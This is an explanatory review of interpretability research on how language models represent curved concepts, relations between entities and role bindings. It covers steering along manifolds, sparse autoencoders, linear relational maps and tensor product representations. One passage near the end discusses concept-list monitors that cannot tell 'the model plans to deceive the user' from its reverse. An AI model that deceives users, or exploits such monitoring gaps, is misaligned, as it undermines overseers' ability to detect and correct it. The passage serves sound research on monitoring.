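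T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar curves in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models. In Llama-3.1-8B, three directions captured 97.1% of the variance in the average vectors, and a linear probe explained 79% of the variation in the count. GPT-2 models predicted only 12% to 20% of line breaks correctly, and the curve in GPT-2 was less regular. However, T-Tech wrapped every text to 150 characters, so the count and the number of characters remaining always added up to 150, and the probes couldn't distinguish them. T-Tech also didn't run any interventions.

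*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found a more limited role for the curve. Removing the helix had little effect on line breaks at widths up to 150 characters but increased errors on wider lines. The model may have another source for the count at ordinary widths. The result is still puzzling, because the activations also followed the helix less closely on the wider lines.

### Steering a car along a curve

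If a concept lies on a curve, steering along a straight line can take the model into states that never occur naturally. Straight-line steering from h₀ to h₁ passes through the points

h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁

as t goes from 0 to 1. On a circle, going from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) this way leads through the centre, (0, 0), which doesn't correspond to any value of the concept. Following the circle instead leads through (0, 1), which does. The problem is smaller for short steps. Halfway between two points 10 degrees apart, the straight path is only 0.4% closer to the centre than the circle is.

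Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* with a small network trained on images of a simulated car in a valley. Given an image and an action, such as accelerating to the left, the network predicts the next image. Its first part, the encoder, turns each image into a vector of 64 numbers. As the car moves across the valley, this vector traces a curve that folds back on itself, so positions far apart in the valley can have similar vectors.

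The researchers moved the vector in 20 steps from a position on the left to one on the right. Along the straight path, the predicted images showed a blurred car or one in an ambiguous place, and then the car jumped to its destination. Along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the company Goodfire, adds that some straight paths pass through the vector for an unrelated position, which makes the car suddenly appear there.

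Wurgaft and colleagues also compared distances between the network's internal states with distances between its outputs. The correlation was 0.99 for distances along the curve and 0.06 for straight-line distances. But they computed these "outputs" from the encoder's own vectors, based on how close each vector was to the average for each position. The high correlation therefore partly results from how the outputs were computed, so the predicted images are better evidence.

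In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers steered the answers to questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" When they steered along the curve, the most likely answer moved from one day to the next in order. Along the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes words that weren't days became more likely than any single day. Averaged over weekdays, months, letters and ages, the deviation from the model's unsteered answers was 2.8 times smaller along the curve than along the straight path.

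They also worked backwards, searching for internal states that would produce a natural sequence of answers, without requiring those states to lie on the curve. The resulting paths were closer to the curve than straight lines were. For weekdays, their agreement with the curve scored 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, it scored only 0.47, compared with 0.24.

These experiments changed layer 28, while Feucht and colleagues found that Llama does its calendar addition in layer 18. The experiments therefore show that the curve affects the model's answer, but not that the model calculates the answer by moving along it. The evidence from line breaking is stronger on this point because the researchers traced how attention heads rotate the curve.

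Straight-line steering can also change an attribute that was meant to stay fixed. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a language model predicted numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Steering the mean of its predictions in a straight line pushed them far from a normal distribution with the original spread. The predictions stayed closer to that distribution when the steering followed the curve in the model's representations.

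### How a dictionary breaks up a curve

SAEs tend to divide a curve among many entries, none of which shows the whole curve. Four entries, one each for right, left, up and down, are enough to rebuild every point on a circle. But the sparsity penalty favours a separate entry for each part of the curve, just as it favours a single entry for "red circle".

Goodfire gives an example from a language model that arranges words along a curve by how well they rhyme with "-ore". "Door" is at one end, near-rhymes such as "car" are further along, and poor rhymes such as "wire" are at the other end. Rebuilding this curve involved 23 SAE entries, whose automatically generated labels included words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation", human evolutionary history and the sides of triangles. Many of the labels mention words that contain "or", but none mentions rhyme.

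Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B. For each known curve, they added the most useful entries one at a time and measured how well these rebuilt it. The reconstruction kept improving until they had used many more entries than the curve had dimensions. For years, some entries responded to the last digit, and so became active once a decade, while others responded to the decade itself. On a curve for temperature, an entry labelled as cold weather covered one end and one labelled as extreme heat covered the other, according to Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*

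Grouping dictionary entries can sometimes recover a curve that was split among them. Bhalla and colleagues grouped entries that tended to be active together or to exclude one another. This recovered the curves for temperature and colour, and revealed a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They regard the method as a workaround, because entries with several meanings blur the groups. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes dictionaries whose basic unit is a small group of directions that switch on together, so one unit can represent a whole curve.

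### One curve or several directions

Six directions can also describe a curve in six dimensions, since every point on the curve is a weighted sum of those directions. Ten dictionary entries described the character count almost as well. These results count against the version of the linear representation hypothesis in which each concept has one direction, whose strength gives the value. They don't refute every version because, as Goodfire acknowledges, some definitions of "linear" allow curved geometry.

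A list of directions doesn't show which combinations of strengths occur. Most points in the six-dimensional space don't correspond to any count, and steering along a single direction doesn't account for this. After finding one boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues also used the curve to predict correctly that there would be others, because one head couldn't bend the output enough by itself.

Linear methods still work well for many purposes. A linear probe could read the count, and the model's final decision about the line break was close to linear. Goodfire calls linear models "surprisingly powerful" and expects straight-line steering to work whenever a concept lies along a line.

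Curves are also easiest to find when researchers already know the order of the values. Wurgaft and colleagues used the order of days, months, letters and ages to fit their curves. They don't know whether more abstract behaviour, such as refusing a request or flattering the user, has a similar shape. Bhalla and colleagues describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope, because nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

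Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the counting mechanism with only probes and activation patching. They made little progress because they didn't know what to look for, even though counting is a familiar task. They didn't know that they had to separate the character count from the line width, or that the model represented the width only at line breaks. They learned this from the dictionary entries, and found the curve that connected the entries only afterward.

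## Countries and capitals: relations as maps between vectors

The curve for character counts represents the values of a single quantity, whereas "Paris is the capital of France" states a relation between two things. The same relation must also link Japan to Tokyo. Researchers write such facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris). If subjects and objects have vectors, the relation can be a rule for getting from the subject's vector to the object's, and a network then needs only one rule for all the pairs.

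### Three formulas for a relation

The simplest rule adds the same vector r to every subject s to reach the object o:

o ≈ s + r

This is the constant offset behind word analogies such as king − man + woman. An affine map first multiplies the subject by a matrix W, which can stretch, rotate or discard parts of it, and then adds a constant vector b:

o ≈ Ws + b

A bilinear score doesn't produce an object. It takes a subject and a candidate object and returns a number, which should be high if the fact is true:

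score = sᵀMo

Here M is the relation's matrix, and sᵀ is the subject's vector written as a row.

In an invented example, France is (1, 0), Japan is (0, 1), Paris is (1, 3) and Tokyo is (3, 1). The offset from France to Paris is (0, 3), while the offset from Japan to Tokyo is (3, 0). The best single compromise is their average, (1.5, 1.5), but adding it to France gives (2.5, 1.5), which is closer to Tokyo than to Paris. An affine map can reach both capitals exactly. If W has the rows (0, 2) and (2, 0) and b is (1, 1), multiplying France by W gives (0, 2), and adding b gives (1, 3), which is Paris. The same map takes Japan to Tokyo. If M has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), the bilinear score is 3 for each true pair and 1 for each false pair.

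The perfect fit means little, because this affine map has six adjustable numbers and only four coordinates to match. A map has to work for countries that were not used to build it. This matters even more in real models such as GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. It has 4,096 units per position, so a single W contains more than 16 million numbers.

The formulas also differ in which relations they can express. An offset doesn't change the distances between subjects, so it can't map all French speakers to the single vector for "French". A matrix can, by discarding the differences between them. The bilinear score works in both directions because sᵀMo equals oᵀMᵀs, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. If M scores countries against their capitals, Mᵀ is the matrix for the reverse relation.

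### Relations with their own parameters

The matrix form goes back to linear relational embedding, which Paccanaro and Hinton developed around 2000, building on Hinton's work from the 1980s. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) explains that this method represents each concept as a list of n numbers and each relation as an n-by-n matrix, without the constant b.

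Researchers later applied the same idea to knowledge graphs, which are collections of triples. Many knowledge-graph models learn a vector for each entity and separate parameters for each relation, such as an offset or a matrix. RESCAL, from 2011, uses the bilinear score and learns one matrix M per relation. In such a model, "capital of" is easy to locate because the designers gave each relation its own parameters.

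The drawback is that a relation missing from the training data has no parameters. *Knowledge Reasoning Language Model* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution, ULTRA, which Galkin and colleagues introduced in 2024. ULTRA builds a second graph whose nodes are the relations. The edges record how relations share entities, for example when the objects of one are subjects of another. A graph neural network then computes a vector for each relation from its position in this graph, so the model can handle relations it has never seen.

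A language model receives relations as words, as in "The capital of France is", and has no dedicated place for them, so researchers have to infer any map between vectors from how the model processes those words.

### Deriving a map from a language model

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested affine maps in transformers. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick had already tested constant offsets in language models earlier that year. Hernandez and colleagues took s from an intermediate layer at the subject's last token, and o from the last layer, at the position where the model predicts the object. Many nonlinear steps lie between the two. Together these steps form a function F, which the researchers approximated in the way a tangent approximates a curve. For a known subject s₀, they computed the Jacobian J, a table of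 derivatives that shows how much each unit of o changes when each unit of s changes slightly. Near s₀,

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + [F(s₀) − Js₀]

This has the affine form, with J as W and the bracket as b. They averaged W and b over eight examples, such as eight countries with their capitals. W comes from the model's own derivatives, so the method has no probe that could learn the task by itself. The resulting slopes were too shallow, so they multiplied W by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J).

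They then measured faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model rank the same token first. Across 47 relations, the constant raised GPT-J's average faithfulness from 43% to 59%. Almost half of the relations exceeded 60%, and capitals reached 84% to 87%, depending on the wording of the prompt. The dataset has only 24 countries, so the figure for capitals rests on few cases. A constant offset did worse, and so did an affine map applied to the subject's static embedding. The result for the static embedding suggests that the early layers have to add information about a subject before a linear map can extract it.

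Linear methods failed on some relations. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness on that relation. The results were worst for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

To test whether the model uses what the map describes, they ran it backwards. Changing the answer from o to o′ should require changing the subject's vector by

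Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

The researchers used an approximate inverse that leaves out W's weakest directions, since inverting those mostly amplifies noise. After one such edit, GPT-J completed "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar" instead of "trumpet". The edits succeeded 92% to 94% of the time for capitals and 81% on average. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the layer and the number of directions for each relation to maximize the edits' success.

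The map can also recover a fact from the subject's vector when the model's output contradicts that fact. When a prompt contains the false statement that the capital of England is Oslo twice, GPT-J repeats "Oslo". It gave the true answer on 2% of 11,891 such prompts. When Hernandez and colleagues applied the relation's map to the vector for the last mention of the subject, the true answer ranked first 54% of the time and in the top three 71% of the time.

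### What the matrix and the constant contribute

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tested whether W is specific to "capital of" by replacing it with another relation's matrix in the language model OLMo-3-7B. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia, and for which the model knew both cities. The affine map for capitals gave the right answer for 12 of them. When they kept its b but replaced its W with the matrix for largest cities, it still named 12 capitals. With b alone, it named none.

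So W seems to supply what is specific to the country, while b determines which of its cities the map returns. But capital and largest city are closely related. When the researchers took W from a prompt about currencies instead, the map still got only 6 of the 12 capitals it had previously gotten right.

Maps for other related relations are also partly interchangeable. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Three of the maps give the gender that a model associates with an occupation, a university degree or a personal characteristic. Each of these was about 65% accurate on all three relations. The researchers scored answers against the correct object instead of the model's own prediction, so their percentages aren't comparable with those of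 Hernandez and colleagues. They conclude that a map extracts a broad property, such as a gender or a country, rather than encoding one particular relation.

This overlap helps explain why 47 maps, with 788 million numbers in their matrices, fit into a shared, compressed model with fewer than a million parameters. Not every overlap comes from shared meaning, though. The map for a word's first letter also worked on superlatives, probably because "tallest" starts like "tall". The compressed model produced good maps for new relations only when they were nearly equivalent to a relation it had trained on. It did much better in arithmetic, where it reached 96% on held-out relations such as "plus 6".

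How much W and b each contribute depends on the relation. Xia and Kalita removed b from GPT-J's maps and found that W alone matched the model 90% of the time on 14 word-form relations, such as singular to plural, compared with 95% for the full map. On other relations, removing b lowered the match from 61% to 40%. They also tested the colours of things in several languages with Llama-7b, where W alone scored 19%, adding b to the subject without W scored 45%, and the full map scored 70%. For plurals, then, W must encode most of the relation, unlike in the swap between capitals and largest cities.

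### Answers already in the subject's vector

In OLMo-3-7B, the map for capitals had a faithfulness of 87.5%, while the map from people to their fathers had 7.5%. Rohweder and colleagues examined whether the subjects themselves explain this difference. They computed derivatives using only the neutral prompt "[name] is known for", and checked how highly the resulting readout ranked the answer the model gives when asked about a specific relation. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74, and in six other models at between 0.43 and 0.69. The readout from a country's vector apparently tends to rank its capital highly, while the readout from a person's vector rarely does so for their father.

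The number of possible answers matters too. Landmarks are not mainly known for their continent, yet the map from landmarks to continents had a faithfulness of 92%, presumably because there are few continents to choose from. Some high scores are artefacts of checking only an answer's first token. The map from people to their universities scored 59%, but the model's answer for 54 of the 91 people was just "University". Two relations about the dates of presidents first scored 100% because the map and the model both produced the space before the year. After Rohweder and colleagues corrected this, the scores fell to 74% and 79%.

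Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, 2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations. Each subject's vector came to approximate a sum of parts, one for each relation's answer, and the MLP passed on the part for the relation in the prompt. When the researchers changed one part, the model's answer for that relation changed and its other answers mostly stayed the same.

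They then froze the MLP, invented new facts and wrote them into the subjects' vectors. The model answered a substantial share of the questions about these facts correctly without retraining, so its MLP had learned to select answers instead of storing them. The errors of models with too few units also fit this account, since 78% to 84% of those errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject.

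Pretrained models show part of the same pattern. In five language models, Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear readouts for attributes of people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. The readouts worked best from about halfway to four-fifths of the way through the layers. They also checked three of the models on a benchmark built from Wikipedia, where the correct answer came first 53% to 55% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 14% to 18%. But they intervened only in their small models, so it is unclear whether the pretrained ones select answers the same way.

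A map can also fail because of how researchers estimate it. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, replaced the derivatives with a linear probe. They trained the probe to predict, from a sentence's vector alone, the probabilities that the model gives to each answer when asked about the sentence. Training minimises the KL divergence, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The questions were about the sentence's language, its tense, whether it is subjective and whether it is true.

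In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's agreement with the model about the language was 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The derivative method came close to the probe only on truth. The probe could detect language and tense in the early layers, while subjectivity and truth were clearest in the middle layers. The probe's success shows that the derivative method can miss linear structure, so that method's low scores are weaker evidence that a relation is nonlinear. But these questions have between 2 and 20 possible answers, so the result doesn't show that the names of chief executives are linearly readable too.

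### Facts in reverse

A map from France to Paris doesn't provide a map from Paris to France. Language models have a similar weakness, called the reversal curse. After training on "A is the parent of B", a model often fails to infer that B is the child of A.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, studied this with 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, the training data left out who was whose father or mother, but included facts such as who was whose son or husband. The researchers trained 27 transformers with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. All 27 memorised the training facts, but with little weight decay, none could reliably infer the missing ones. With more weight decay, some models inferred them almost perfectly, while others still failed.

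The researchers then fitted all three formulas to a successful model and a failed one. In the middle layers of the successful model, the bilinear score picked the right relative more than 95% of the time. The offset and the affine map stayed near one third, about as accurate as guessing when given the family and the relation but not the subject. The fitted matrices also behaved like relations. Transposing the matrix for "husband" gave a usable matrix for "wife", and multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gave one for "father", but none of this worked in the failed model.

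The difference matters for model editing, which changes a stored fact without retraining the whole model. Kim and colleagues changed who a model stored as a woman's husband by adjusting the weights of a single layer. Models with and without the reversal curse both learned the new fact, but only those without it also updated the new husband's wife and the children's father. The accuracy of the bilinear score accounted for 94% of the variation between models in how well they made these further updates.

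The bilinear form's advantage over the affine map may come partly from the method, since the researchers took the affine map from derivatives but fitted M to labelled pairs. The two formulas are also more similar than they look, because the score sᵀMo is the dot product of Mᵀs with o and so contains a linear map from the subject to a vector that picks out the object. Kim and colleagues did not alter the bilinear structure to see whether edits would stop spreading. A model that has learned how families work might show both the structure and the consistent edits without one causing the other. They tested only small models trained on artificial data and leave open whether large pretrained models have this structure.

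### Whether the model uses the map

The edits by Hernandez and colleagues are good evidence that the subject's vector helps determine the answer, and that W identifies directions in which to change it. They are weaker evidence that the model computes Ws + b. On average, the edits worked 81% of the time while the map predicted the model's answer only 59% of the time, so an edit can succeed where the map describes the computation poorly.

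RESCAL stores a matrix for each relation, but nobody has found GPT-J's W in its weights. Researchers calculate W from eight examples, and it summarises the combined effect of many layers. Earlier studies reviewed by Rohweder and colleagues suggest that MLPs add attributes to the subject's vector, that information about the relation reaches the last position, and that attention heads retrieve the requested attribute from the subject. On this account, the model stores no separate "capital" matrix, and the affine map describes the net effect of retrieving one kind of attribute. This would also explain why the matrix for largest cities can replace the one for capitals.

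Still, the map is more than an arbitrary fit, because it predicts answers for countries that were not used to calculate it, and the same procedure fails for chief executives. For capitals, the map is a good approximation to what the model does with familiar countries, but it is less reliable for countries that appear less often in text. In the test with 22 countries, it gave the right capital for 7 of the 9 countries from the original dataset but only 5 of the 13 that the researchers had added. It gave "Geneva" for Switzerland and "Paris" for Morocco, although the model itself gave the right capitals. A full account would have to identify the attention heads that retrieve capitals and explain how they produce Bern where the linear map gives Geneva.

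## Who did what to whom: combining concepts with roles

A model can learn once that Paris is the capital of France, but it has to work out who chased whom in each new sentence. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words. If a network represented a sentence by adding one vector per concept, as the simplest reading of the linear representation hypothesis suggests, both sentences would get the same vector. For example, if cats is (1, 2), chase is (1, 1) and dogs is (3, 1), the sum is (5, 4) in either order.

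A network or a brain has to record which thing goes with which position. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. It arises wherever order matters, as in 4 − 7 and 7 − 4.

One solution is to have a separate concept for every combination, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object", so that the two sums differ. But the network would then need a direction for every word in every position, and nothing would connect the two directions for cats. Another solution, which needs fewer separate vectors, is a rule that builds each combination from one vector for the word and one for the position.

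### Multiplying a word by its role

Paul Smolensky proposed such a rule, the tensor product representation, in 1987. It calls the elements of a structure fillers and their positions roles. To bind a filler f to a role r, it takes their outer product, f ⊗ r, which is a table of every number in f multiplied by every number in r. The tables for all the pairs are then added:

T = Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role be (1, 1). The verb adds the same table to both sentences, so the example leaves it out. Each pair of brackets below is one row of a two-by-two table.

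| Sentence | Subject ⊗ its role | Object ⊗ its role | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (1, 0), (2, 0) | (3, 3), (1, 1) | (4, 3), (3, 1) |
| Dogs chase cats | (3, 0), (1, 0) | (1, 1), (2, 2) | (4, 1), (3, 2) |

The sums now differ, and a step called unbinding recovers the filler of any role. It multiplies the table by a vector u whose dot product is 1 with the wanted role and 0 with every other role:

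T uⱼ = Σᵢ fᵢ (rᵢ · uⱼ) = fⱼ

For the subject, u is (1, −1). Its dot product with each row gives (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), the vector for cats, in the first sentence and (4 − 1, 3 − 2) = (3, 1), the vector for dogs, in the second. For the object, u is (0, 1). Unbinding is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, so adding a third role for the verb would require role vectors with at least three numbers.

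A network's hidden state is a list, so researchers flatten the table into a list, multiply it by a matrix W and add a constant vector b. The individual units may then look meaningless, but the structure remains. For example, changing the subject from cats to dogs still adds the same vector, whatever the rest of the sentence contains.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) uses this property to explain analogies such as king and queen. It also points out that unbinding is a linear readout, so a linear probe for the subject of a sentence could work by unbinding the subject. Tensor products are therefore compatible with much of the evidence that models represent concepts as directions. Each word-role pair still has a direction, but a rule generates it from two reusable parts, one for the word and one for the role.

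### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

Smolensky proposed how a network could represent structure. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary networks learn to do this without being designed to. Their method, DISCOVER, dates from 2019, when McCoy and others applied it to recurrent networks.

Their main example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters. The encoder compresses the list into one vector of 64 numbers, and the decoder produces the reversed list from that vector. The researchers first choose the fillers and roles, then fit the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that the equation's output is as close as possible to the encoder's vector. Finally, they give the decoder the equation's vector instead and count how often it still reverses the whole list correctly.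 The fitting never uses the decoder's outputs, so the equation can't simply have been tuned to make the decoder produce the right list.

They tried defining each letter's role by its position from the left, its position from the right, or both. With both, the decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time in all 10 training runs. Positions from the right alone worked almost as well, but positions from the left alone worked poorly, which makes sense for a network that reverses lists. Giving every letter the same role, which amounts to simple addition, also failed.

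McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four kinds of network and three tasks: copying a list of letters, reversing it, and interleaving letters from its two ends. The averages all exceeded 99% except one, which was 97.3%, for a transformer that they made compress the whole list into one vector before reversing it. Extra parameters don't explain the success, because a scheme that defined roles by neighbouring letters had 729 roles and still did worse than the two-sided positions, which had 21.

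In networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, by contrast, an equation with one role for all letters worked reasonably well. The letters' original order is irrelevant to this task. The networks seem to bind letters to positions mainly when the task requires it.

### From full stops to whole prompts

A large language model has no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues began with the vector at the full stop, where information about the whole sentence is first available. For seven models, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct each sentence from this vector. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder made no errors with either the models' own vectors or vectors produced by an equation that used subject, verb and object as roles.

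With more varied sentences, however, roles based on word order worked better than roles based on grammar. The two coincide in the simple sentences because the subject always comes first. The vector at the full stop may therefore mainly encode which noun came first rather than which one acted.

The decoder often did better with the equation's vectors than with the language model's own, even though it had trained on the model's own. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, it reconstructed 96% of the varied sentences from the equation's vectors and 71% from the model's. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model follows the role-filler structure imperfectly, and that the equation gives a cleaner version. But the decoder was a new network, so these results don't show that the language models themselves use the structure.

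For that, they ran GPT-OSS on six tasks from four domains:

- **Arithmetic:** expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3.
- **Logic:** choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises.
- **Code:** predicting the output of short Python functions.
- **Language:** turning a sentence into the passive, the present tense or a question.

They replaced the model's vectors with the equation's for every token in the part of the prompt that varied, in all 25 layers, and left the fixed instructions and examples unchanged. The model then had to answer from the equation's vectors.

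In the best equations, each token's vector contains that token and all the earlier ones, each with a role that depends on its own position and the position of the vector's token. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "helped" would include "spy" as the verb's subject. With these roles, accuracy stayed close to the model's own on all six tasks. The largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Equations that put only one word in each vector did worse.

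GPT-OSS itself was right on 76% of the logic problems, 94% of the passives and more than 96% of the items in every other task. The comparison uses only the number of correct answers, so the model and the equation may have failed on different logic problems even though their scores were similar.

### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

If the equation describes the parts of a vector correctly, researchers should be able to change one part and leave the rest alone. To turn "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" into "the doctor helped the clever lawyer", they subtract "clever" in its old role and add it in the new one:

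h′ = h − W(clever ⊗ subject adjective) + W(clever ⊗ object adjective)

In GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues had to make such an edit in every vector that should contain the word. They tried 31 kinds of edit across the six tasks, and on average the model gave the answer for the altered input 90.3% of the time.

| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Change how many times a Python function repeats a list | 100% |
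| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic expression | 97.8% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

The relative clauses are the most impressive case. The model was rewriting sentences in the present tense, and moving the clause required a verb inside it to change from singular to plural. The model changed the verb even though the edit only moved existing words.

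McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the vectors at the altered word's own position. Replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly at the word's own position and spreads information about structure over the tokens that follow.

To check whether the edits worked by changing word order alone, the researchers compared edits that respected the sentence's structure with edits that respected only its word order. The word-order edits mostly failed, although they succeeded 53% of the time in one condition with relative clauses.

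### Pairs that the equation had never seen

An equation with enough parameters could store "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated items. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs during fitting, such as the letter C in third position, and then tested the equation on lists that contained them. If a network stored every pair separately, the equation would have no basis for predicting the missing ones. At best, it could place the familiar letters and guess the order of the rest, which would succeed one time in six for three unseen pairs.

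The equation did clearly better than this for almost every network. The exceptions were GPT-OSS doing arithmetic and a standard transformer interleaving letters. Arithmetic also had the largest drop in accuracy in the earlier test, so the evidence is weakest for arithmetic, where one might most expect symbols. The researchers note that noise could hide systematic binding in such cases.

This experiment tests the vectors rather than the network's ability to handle new combinations, because the network's training data included all the pairs. Networks often do badly on new combinations. Kim and Linzen found in 2020 that networks trained on text where "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may build systematic vectors only for combinations in its training data. Word2vec, for example, could not complete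 the king and queen analogy if its training text never mentioned queens.

### An address for every fact in a story

A sentence usually has one subject and one object, but a longer text can state several facts about each of several things. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied short stories with three entities and four facts about each. In one story, a boot is manufactured in Mexico and designed in Jordan, and a radio is manufactured in Japan and designed in Brazil. They gave each country two numbers, the first for its entity and the second for its relation, both numbered in order of introduction. Mexico is (1, 1), Jordan (1, 2), Japan (2, 1) and Brazil (2, 2).

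They then looked for these numbers in the vectors for the country names, halfway through Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used partial least squares, a regression that finds the few directions most closely related to the labels. Two to five directions were enough to predict both numbers almost perfectly, but the same method could not predict random labels. Plotted along the top two directions, the countries formed a rough grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other. Qwen3-8B had a similar grid.

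To test whether the model uses the grid, Dai and colleagues gave it a story in which Sean lives in Perm and Jose lives in Berlin, then asked it to complete the comparison "Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The model can take the relation number from "Perm" and the entity number from "Jose", which together give Berlin's cell. When they shifted the relation number in the vector for the example city, the original answer's score fell and the score of the answer in the neighbouring cell rose. They report these changes in score rather than how often the answer switched. Disturbing the grid's directions also reduced accuracy, while disturbing random directions had little effect.

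The numbers are not just positions in the text. The grid largely kept its shape when the stories gave the facts about the second and third entities in a different order, and a readout fitted on one version explained about 80% of the variation in the other. Relations with similar meanings, such as working as a coach and serving as an editor, also had similar places in the grid.

In one test, the model Tulu-2-13B read that a nurse lived in Singapore, a CEO lived in Canada and the person in Canada was female. When the facts contradicted a gender stereotype in this way, the model gave the right gender only about 56% of the time when asked directly. Reading the entity number from the vector for the gender word identified the right person 94% of the time, so the model had bound the facts correctly more often than it answered correctly.

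The evidence for one grid shared by all subjects is weaker. A readout fitted to stories about one subject, such as cities, often worked poorly on another, such as jobs, until the researchers added a correcting vector. But they calculated a separate correction for each cell, so the correction alone could reveal which cell it was for. In some cases, the correction by itself predicted the numbers better than the uncorrected activations did. On real documents, the readout worked better the more a document resembled those used to fit it.

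### Where the two accounts meet

Both accounts separate a thing from its position, and in both, changing the position changes the model's answer as predicted. The grid can also be described in terms of tensor products, with the country as the filler and the cell as its role.

They differ in how the parts combine. In the grid, the entity number and the relation number each shift the vector along their own direction, and the shifts add. Addition is enough because "Mexico" and "Jordan" have separate vectors at separate tokens, so their addresses can't be mixed up. Multiplication is needed when several pairs share one vector, as in the list-reversing network. McCoy and colleagues found something similar in standard transformers working on letter lists, where an equation with one pair per vector was enough.

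The accounts also differ in scope, since DISCOVER tries to rebuild the entire vector, while the grid occupies at most a handful of 4,096 dimensions and leaves the rest unexplained. A grammatical role such as "subject" means the same thing in every sentence, but entity number 2 can be a boot in one story and a person in the next.

### Roles that a list of concepts would miss

Researchers who monitor a model by listing its active concepts face the binding problem again, because "the model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model" would produce the same list. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested a method that describes a model's activity using directions that each make the model more likely to produce a single word.

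The test sentences described, for example, a doctor treating a nurse or a nurse treating a doctor. In three models, a linear probe on the full vector at the end of the sentence identified who did what with 97.5% to 98.9% accuracy. On the part of the vector described by the 16 most active word directions, accuracy was only 57.3% to 58.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Random subspaces of the same size did slightly better. Word directions can still matter for roles, however. Removing the ten most active ones at the noun itself cut one model's accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%.

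The successful probes did not transfer to new words. When Dawlah and colleagues fitted a probe to two pairs of nouns and tested it on a third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 28.3%. This looks like evidence against a shared "subject" role, but tensor products don't predict that such a probe should transfer. In the toy example, the difference between the two sentences is

(cats − dogs) ⊗ (subject − object)

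which depends on the animals as well as the roles. A probe that learns this direction needn't work for drivers and passengers. Unbinding avoids the problem because it first recovers whichever word is the subject. It doesn't explain why accuracy fell below chance, which Dawlah and colleagues attribute to the probing set-up.

### How much of the processing is symbolic

For more than three decades, cognitive scientists have argued over whether neural networks make symbols unnecessary or succeed only by implementing a symbol system. McCoy and colleagues take a middle position, that networks approximate symbolic structure. Their edits succeeded 90.3% of the time, which fits this view, since a true symbol system would have responded correctly every time.

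Their evidence comes from tasks that a short program could solve perfectly, so we can learn little from it about ordinary conversation, where meaning is often vague and depends on statistical associations. The equation leaves a good deal unexplained even for rigid sentences. Zhang and McCoy fitted it to sentences with one fixed template, 77 occupations and five verbs. It explained more than 90% of the variation in models designed to produce sentence vectors, but for language models they report only that it explained more than 60%. The remainder could be noise or information that the role-filler scheme doesn't cover.

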